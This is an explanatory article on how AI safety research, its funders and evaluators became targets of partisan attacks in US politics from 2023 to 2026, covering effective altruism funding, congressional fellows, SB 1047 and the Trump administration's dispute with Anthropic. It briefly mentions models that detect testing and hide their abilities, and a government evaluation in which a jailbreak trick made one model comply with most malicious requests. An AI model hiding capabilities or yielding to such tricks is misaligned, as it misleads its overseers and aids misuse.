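# Partisan attacks on AI safety work in US politics

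## AI safety organisations, their funders and how an issue becomes partisan

Partisan attacks on AI safety work are efforts by American politicians, officials, investors and campaign groups to discredit research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by tying the research or the researchers to a political side. Since 2023 opponents have called the work "woke", a front for a philanthropic movement known as effective altruism, or one company's attempt at regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by pressing for requirements that small competitors cannot afford to meet. Some of these charges contain a good deal of truth and others almost none. Judging them requires some knowledge of who does the work, who pays for it, and how a technical question becomes partisan.

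### Who does AI safety work

AI safety work means research, testing and advocacy that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of it. The outline of the technical part is fairly settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts the research into four areas. In risk assessment, researchers estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. An "uplift study", for instance, measures how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. Development covers stating what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result. Control means watching a system once it is running and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience, which became a separate area in the 2026 edition, means preparing for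 failures that the other measures don't prevent, such as by repairing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing incident reports.

The harms on that agenda include cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual images of children, chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs, and models that can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. None of these seems to be a Democratic or a Republican concern by nature. But Casper and Mindermann exclude policy research, and most of the quarrels start over policy. Someone can accept that a model can help with a cyberattack without supporting a licensing law. Supporters still have to argue for the law, and some people would gain from it while others would lose.

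The companies that build the most capable models, which people in the field call laboratories, also do safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had staff among the Singapore contributors. The main reason for outside testing is that these companies sell the products they test.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator, meaning an organisation outside AI companies that tests their models or checks their safety claims. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts significant amounts of free tokens, the units companies use to measure how much their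 models are used.

Governments have also set up testing bodies. The American one, in the Commerce Department, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with an allocation of $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The British institute is part of the UK Cabinet Office. It researches the risks of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce them.

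Advocacy groups try to change laws or public opinion. The most frequently mentioned are the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. People from all three contributed to the Singapore agenda, so critics can fairly say that researchers and campaigners are not clearly separate.

### Effective altruism and the money

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities they can find. The movement's early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals.

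The method effective altruists used to choose malaria as a cause also led them to AI. Coefficient Giving (2025), the main EA-linked funder of AI safety, compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further money could achieve). A catastrophe from AI would affect everyone alive. For "longtermists", the effective altruists who put great weight on protecting future generations, it would also affect everyone who might have lived later. Ten years ago, very few donors funded work on it. Such a cause can rank near the top even for someone who thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, but the ranking then depends on a probability nobody knows how to measure. Coefficient Giving largely accepts this. When the goal is to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, its staff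 rely on qualitative comparisons because they find formal cost-effectiveness calculations less informative.

Effective altruists still prioritise causes other than AI. About 3,000 people rated causes for the *EA Survey*, and global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity scored clearly higher than the rest. But Forlini reports that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do great good and great harm, and that many went into safety research in particular.

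Most of the funding for AI safety organisations traces back to one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple have given away more than $4 billion with the help of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, which recommends charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has backed AI safety since 2015. Its grants have also supported trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns against lead poisoning and factory farming, and the movement to loosen zoning rules so that builders can put up more housing.

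*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to hold to the goals and behaviour people intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that is not an AI company, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three.

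The field has other donors. METR's include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and the *ai safety funder bulletin* lists several smaller funds, including one that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Still, a critic can build a serious case from these facts alone. A field that depends this heavily on one funder may come to share the funder's assumptions, and researchers may hesitate to publish something that would embarrass it. Some people also appear at more than one organisation. Coefficient Giving describes Ryan Greenblatt as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. The field also has ties to AI companies. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017,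 and that *Time* magazine found deep EA connections among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist.

The facts do not support the further claim that concern about AI risk is simply a product of effective altruism (EA). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member. Some of those experts may well be effective altruists, but the governments that nominated panel members are not part of that movement.

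Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was EA's standard bearer, in Scribner's phrase, until FTX collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Opponents could then bring up his conviction whenever EA was discussed, although the fraud had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. It is fair to ask which groups took his money and what they did about it afterwards, but bringing him up is no substitute for responding to someone's test results.

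The effective altruism (EA) movement also leans left. Forlini cites the finding that about 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the community placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Only 4.5% placed themselves on the right, and another 7.3% called themselves libertarian. The survey had 2,078 respondents, and nobody knows how well they represent the whole movement. They are also not a sample of AI safety researchers, many of whom have no connection with EA. The survey is decent evidence that effective altruists lean left and weaker evidence about the politics of the people who test AI models, but it provides no evidence about whether the tests are sound.

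### How an issue becomes partisan

Most voters have no settled opinion on whether a company should let outsiders test a model before release. On matters like this, they tend to take their opinions from party leaders, who sometimes choose a position for reasons that have little to do with the matter itself, such as a donor's interest or a chance to embarrass the other side. If leaders of both parties say roughly the same thing, or each party is divided internally, supporters get no clear signal. Once the leaders divide along party lines, supporters receive a party cue, which is a signal from their own side's leaders about what to think. A person with no time to read evaluation reports can reasonably rely on the judgement of a politician who shares their values, but the cue may carry no information about whether a report was right.

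Opponents can make an issue partisan faster by associating it with people their audience already dislikes. The term "pre-deployment evaluation" provokes little reaction, but "woke" and "doomer", a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe, do. Listeners can then judge the sort of person who worries about a model without deciding anything about the model itself. EA is easy to attack this way, as Trump administration officials found in September 2026. Its members are mostly male, white, young and highly educated, which Forlini observes makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist, and some have argued for open borders. A milder example is the profile of Coefficient Giving on InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, which introduces the funder as a "left-of-center grantmaking coalition". The description is not a smear, but it fits the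 politics of the EA community better than it fits the funder's grants, which support work such as malaria vaccines and looser zoning. It also gives conservative readers a reason to distrust the funder before they read about any of its grants.

Gun control went through something similar. Until the late 1970s, Americans argued about it mainly as a matter of crime and public safety. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention, members who wanted to fight for the right to bear arms took control of the organisation from leaders more interested in hunting and marksmanship. Over the following decades, a person's view of guns became a marker of party identity. Yet voters in both parties still widely support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

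Partisan polarisation means that the parties' positions move further apart, either among politicians (elite polarisation) or among voters (mass polarisation). Officials can denounce AI safety groups for years while their own voters still want safety testing. Only polls and experiments with party cues can establish whether this is the case in the United States. A split among politicians is enough to stop a bill this year, while a split among voters makes it politically risky for any politician to change course later, whatever new evidence emerges.

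### Telling a smear from fair scrutiny

A smear campaign is a sustained effort to discredit a person or group by false, misleading or guilt-by-association claims instead of answering their findings. People under criticism are quick to use the word, so it needs a test that their friends cannot bend. Four questions do most of the work:

- Is the claim true?
- Is it relevant to the findings?
- Does the speaker disclose an interest in the matter?
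- Does the speaker apply the same standard to their own side?

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator called Alder Testing reports that a new model from a company named Corvane wrote working attack code in 31 of 50 trials. A trade association, the Prairie Technology League, responds with a month of advertisements claiming that Alder is a left-wing front funded by a Democratic billionaire.

If a Democratic billionaire does supply 40% of Alder's budget, the League is using a true fact to smear Alder. Calling Alder a "front" is false unless the donor has some say over what it publishes. The donor's politics are not relevant to the figure of 31, which Corvane can check by running the trials again. If the donor held a large stake in Corvane's chief competitor, that would be relevant, and Alder should have disclosed it. The League does not disclose in its advertisements that Corvane provides a third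 of its income. The previous month, it also praised a flattering test by a firm that Corvane had hired, without saying who paid for the test.

Now a reporter covers the same study and tells readers that the newspaper licenses its archive to Corvane. The reporter asks whether Alder fixed its 50 trials in advance, why it has not published the prompts, and whether free computing from a competitor affected which model it tested. The reporter puts the same questions to the firm Corvane hired. This could hurt Alder far more than the advertisements did, but it is fair, because any of the answers might change what the finding is worth.

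Of the four questions, truth and relevance decide whether a charge counts against the findings. Disclosure and consistency are only evidence of good faith, and a hypocrite with a stake in the issue can still be right. A single false statement may be an honest mistake. It becomes a campaign only through repetition, usually after a correction.

Criticism of the field can be severe without being partisan. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" seems slightly too strong, given the government's testing agreements, but ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the public gains little from the government's testing. The criticism is about whether anyone should believe the test results,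 and it applies to every company and evaluator, whatever their politics.

### What to ask of each attack

The attacks since 2023 differ a good deal in their targets and honesty. For each one, it helps to know what the critics alleged, who they were, who funded them, how much of the allegation is true, and what followed.

The question about money is often the hardest to answer, because American law lets much of it stay hidden. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors, but a donor may be a group that need not name its own, and spending by such groups is called dark money. Astroturf is a paid campaign made to look like a spontaneous popular movement. Both supporters and opponents of AI safety can use all three.

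It is usually easier to judge whether an accusation is true by checking each claim in it separately. Calling an organisation "an EA-funded front", for example, implies both that EA donors fund it and that they control it, and grant records can confirm only the funding.

An attack on AI safety work might be followed by a lost contract, a subpoena, a resignation, a failed bill, or preemption, meaning a federal law or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. In April 2026, for example, the government fired the new director of what is now CAISSI within days of hiring him. His successor resigned after a few months, and by August members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped. These events came after three years of attacks on AI safety work, which is a reason to look for a connection, but they could have happened in the same order without one.

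## The first attacks, 2023 to 2025

### The fellows

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon revealed that Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government for a limited time. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists the host offices. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, each had a fellow. The three were the chief partners of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, on AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked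 for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and for the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

In 2023, the critics in Bordelon's story complained that the fellows would make Congress too easy on the technology industry. They feared that talk of long-term risks would distract lawmakers from more immediate rules that would constrain the companies. People who make that complaint usually want more regulation. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, then retold the story and called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing" organisation. Within a year, a Republican senator was citing the same fellows as evidence that the field wanted too much regulation.

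The claims about the money are accurate. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, added $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Lazzaro's word "covertly" is harder to defend, because Open Philanthropy had published the names of its first 15 technology policy fellows and described their placements on its own website. Still, a lobbyist or voter meeting with an aide might not know who was paying the aide.

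There is little evidence that the funder controlled the fellows. Open Philanthropy denied any role in choosing them. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs a fellow's work. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from it. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against heavy regulation. But Horizon's own profiles describe two fellows who worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists support, and both received offers to stay on in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked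 whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. The criticism holds even if nobody ever told a fellow what to do, because a donor can pay for people who already share its view of the problem, and congressional offices short of technical staff tend to accept free help. Other industries and causes do the same, so the complaint is about how Congress staffs itself, but it is fair and applies to this funder as much as to any other.

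### RAND and the House Science Committee

In December 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the federal government since the 1940s, had supplied substantial written drafts for President Biden's 30 October executive order on AI, especially for section 4. That section required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that the funder gave RAND $10.5 million that same October, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny.

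RAND did not deny helping with the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quoted its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, who said RAND's purpose was to produce research on the issues of the day and share it. Much of the advice was also public before Biden signed the order, so anyone who disliked the ideas could have read them. About six weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas later pointed out that all six appeared in the order. He presented this as proof of outsized influence, and it is decent evidence for that claim.

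Members of the House Science Committee asked the better question of whether the research was any good. The order had given new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would fund outside researchers. On 14 December, six members of the committee wrote to NIST's director. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the signers were three Republicans and three Democrats, including the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They complained that studies in the field often cited one another and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts, and that NIST had announced no open competition for its planned grants. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's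 influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND.

Their letter easily passes the tests of fair scrutiny, and an open competition is an ordinary safeguard in a small field with few funders. The signers' later actions also suggest good faith. In February 2024 three of the six joined a request for an extra $10 million to set up the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Tech Policy Press reported that in September the committee, still under Lucas, advanced a bill for a federal centre to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems.

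Four senators, two from each party, had asked for the same $10 million in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Three of them, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, had hosted fellows, and the fourth, Maria Cantwell, chaired the Commerce Committee, which had also hosted one. But the House Science Committee was on Lazzaro's list too, and its leaders wrote the most sceptical letter of the period, so hosting a fellow evidently didn't determine what an office would do.

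The story was still in the news in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used public records to show that Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan then helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. The records also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary, so in this case taxpayers paid it. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them.

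### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into the fellows in July 2024. He focused on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he reasoned that agencies had carried out more than 100 actions under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and that borrowed staff might explain how. He asked four agencies for records. Congress had good reason to ask, because agencies do not have to report such loans to the government's personnel office.

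Cruz wrote that because Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and two departments, large AI companies were "in effect" shaping policy against their competitors. That conclusion went further than his evidence, since Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008 and Open Philanthropy belonged to no AI company. The announcement did not mention a more relevant tie, Moskovitz's major investment in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021. According to the Washington Examiner, the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Readers of the work he funds ought to know about a financial interest that large in one developer, even if he never acted on it.

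In September Cruz added the charge that would divide the parties most. It depended on an ambiguity in the word "safety", which Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* had traced that June. Researchers first used "AI safety" to refer to the danger that an advanced system might turn against people. Later the phrase also covered bias in software that screens borrowers or job applicants, and after ChatGPT it covered the filters that companies added to stop chatbots from producing falsehoods and hate speech. Some filters went too far, and an image generator that its makers had adjusted to show more than white faces could draw America's founding fathers as Black men. Many conservatives took this as proof that AI companies were "woke", and Elon Musk campaigned for a version of AI safety that meant removing such filters.

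In his letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz treats all these meanings as one. He wrote that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to take down posts it considered harmful, and was now using the same vague language of harm about AI. Vice President Harris had called disinformation one of the great threats to democracy. RAND had held government contracts for research on misinformation, and two of its researchers had proposed that the federal government consider basic content-moderation rules for AI. Cruz concluded that companies would have to report how well their models met "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards".

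NIST's guidance on generative AI did list misinformation and hate speech as risks, and people who don't trust officials to decide what is false have reason to object. But section 4's reporting duty applied to models that could seriously help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or escaping human control. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and told Matheny that he sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months earlier, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

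The inquiry into foreign influence came in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose that work. GovAI had answered federal requests for comment, spoken at a Senate forum, sent staff to lobby in Washington, and was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz also said that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office".

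Cruz's legal argument had some basis. The act defines political activity very broadly, and he noted that its exemption for academic work covers only groups that do nothing else. His political argument was much weaker. He wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", and his evidence was that it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He said that people who worry about AI safety define it as disinformation, bias and environmental harm, but the international scientific report he cited also deals at length with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The federal draft he accused GovAI of shaping was about preventing the misuse of dangerous models, including for weapons and cyberattacks. None of this affects whether GovAI had to register, but it shows how Cruz used the legal question to make a political argument. GovAI told Reuters that it was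 aware of his request.

Sen. Ted Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025, and the label "woke" was soon applied to groups with little connection to catastrophic risk. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls the Future of Privacy Forum, which had worked on an AI bill in Texas, a "woke AI nonprofit."

### SB 1047 and the jail claim

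The fight over California's Senate Bill 1047, also in 2024, took place largely among Democrats and within the technology industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The version that the California Legislature passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also applied to a modified version of such a model if the modification alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

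Before training one of these models, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model for "critical harms". Critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and harm on the same scale from a model acting with little supervision. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The developer had to publish the protocol with trade secrets removed, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

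Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter opposing California's AI bill, SB 1047, claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

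The jail claim came from earlier drafts of the bill, which required developers to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that perjury in California can bring up to four years in prison. But perjury there requires stating as true something you know to be false. A founder who honestly missed a way to misuse a model would have committed no crime under any draft. In August the legislature removed the perjury clause and left civil penalties for lying to the state, so the jail claim had no basis by the time the bill reached the governor.

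Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identifies the jail claim as one of four significant misrepresentations. Opponents also said that the bill covered small start-ups and academics, and that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety, although the draft at issue asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The fourth claim, which the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li had made, was that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. The article criticizes this claim less harshly, because the bill's wording at the time was loose enough to cause honest confusion until the final amendments fixed it.

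Brookings accuses Andreessen Horowitz of misconstruing who counted as a developer. In its letter to Wiener, the firm argued that three existing models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold and that start-ups would soon follow (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). But that threshold applied to computing used to modify a model that the bill already covered, and the firm's three examples, including GPT-4, had used that much in their original training. The firm also argued that start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million, but its evidence was companies that had raised that much from investors, which does not show that they spent it on training one model.

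Other parts of the letter raise serious objections. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury requires a deliberate act, but argued that executives would be swearing to guesses about the size of future risks. It said a cautious lawyer would tell them to list every imaginable disaster, which would make the certificates useless. The letter also objected that auditors had no agreed standards, and that the bill regulated developers before they had sold anything, whereas American technology law mostly deals with products in use. It made the regulatory capture argument that large companies could absorb the legal costs more easily than small ones. The firm disclosed that it had investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

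Open-source developers had a particular reason to worry. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it cannot control what others do with them. Brookings notes that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. Brookings also says that existing negligence law may already impose much the same duty. But a law written for the purpose could still reasonably make companies more cautious about publishing weights, and start-ups that build on free models would then have fewer to use, even though the bill did not regulate them.

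Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill had exposed divisions within the AI community. Political support did not follow party lines. Musk supported the bill, while several House Democrats, including Lofgren, opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign against the bill, describes how opponents relied on one another's statements. Pelosi cited Li and the House Democrats, whose statements contained errors about the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House Democrats in its letter. Such repetition can make a mistake look like a consensus even if no one lies.

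Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The concern about smaller models suggests a broader law and the concern about basic functions a narrower one, but both are real objections to a threshold based on size. Newsom recruited a group of experts that included Li to advise on safeguards,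 and signed a narrower law the following year.

He did not mention jail or perjury. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, describes the jail rumour as an early attempt to intimidate the industry's critics, and adds that Newsom vetoed the bill even though Brookings had debunked the rumour. That is true, but it doesn't show that the rumour caused the veto. The amendments are better evidence that false claims affected the bill. Brookings thinks the false claim about guarantees probably helped persuade legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar standard of "reasonable care". The perjury clause was also removed after months of talk about prison. The largest concession came instead from a request by Anthropic, when the legislature agreed that the attorney general could sue only after a critical harm had happened or become imminent.

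### The AI Safety Institute loses its name

The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and cancelled Biden's order on its first day. The AI Safety Institute stayed open, but its director left in February. That month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. When cuts to the federal workforce seemed likely to reach NIST, outside groups wrote to ask the administration to protect the government's AI standards work, MeriTalk reported. In March, *Wired* reported that the institute's research partners had received new instructions, which dropped mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to work on reducing "ideological bias".

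On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that for too long people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Cruz had made much the same argument to RAND the previous September. But the new centre's instructions still included much of the institute's old work. It was to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, reach voluntary agreements with companies, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

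Seven weeks later Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites image generators that had changed the race of historical figures as an example of the problem. An action plan released the same day called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk guidance, but also for CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security dangers. In effect, the administration separated the two meanings of "safety" that Cruz had conflated and kept the one concerned with weapons.

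The order is only partly consistent with Republicans' earlier criticism of Biden's officials. Republicans had accused them of wanting to decide what AI may say, and the order has officials judge whether a model's answers are neutral. Its defenders can reply that the government is only choosing what to buy and that companies may sell anything they like to everyone else. That difference is real, but a company that wants federal contracts is unlikely to build one model for the government and another for the public.

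Public testing continued for a while. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested for comparison. CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, so the centre was still examining the content of models' answers.

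By the end of 2025, only Republicans were charging that AI safety was "woke" or a pretext for censorship. The charge had appeared in letters from a Republican chairman and in the title of a presidential order. The other charges were not tied to one party. Critics on the left had been the first to complain about fellows funded by billionaires, members of both parties had questioned the quality of the research, and Democrats had helped venture capital firms defeat SB 1047. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, but critics of the technology companies had been making that argument for years.

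As of late 2026, the federal centre, which has been renamed again, still has agreements to test models before release but no longer publishes its research. Its yearly allocation is $10 million, the same amount that members of both parties requested in early 2024 to get it started.

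## Anthropic and the Trump administration

### An essay and a reply

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark pointed to signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems, but did not think it mattered whether the systems were truly conscious. He was frightened because something complex was going on inside them that nobody could fully explain or predict.

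The next day David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the frustration had been building for months. Sacks had two specific grievances, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*: Anthropic had opposed a provision in Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, and it had endorsed a California safety law, Senate Bill 53.

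According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He strongly agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should do more to help people, for example through advances in medicine. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had publicly praised several of Trump's executive orders and that he had met Trump at an energy summit in July, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). 404 Media saw the statement as an attempt to calm investors. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman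 rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), but he is a major donor to Democrats, so his support probably did little to reassure Republicans.

### Who gains from the rules Anthropic supports

SB 53 is the narrower law that Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

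A critic can make a good case that Anthropic profits from a law like SB 53. The company had published a safety policy since 2023, so it had already done much of the work the law requires, while a rival without a policy would have to start from nothing. Many compliance costs are also fixed. If lawyers, staff and paperwork cost $5 million a year, compliance would take 1% of revenue at a developer with $500 million and 0.05% at one with $10 billion. Other states can copy the law with small differences that raise compliance costs, and legislators can lower the threshold later. Fear is also good advertising, because a model that needs special laws sounds powerful. All of this could be true even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely fears the technology.

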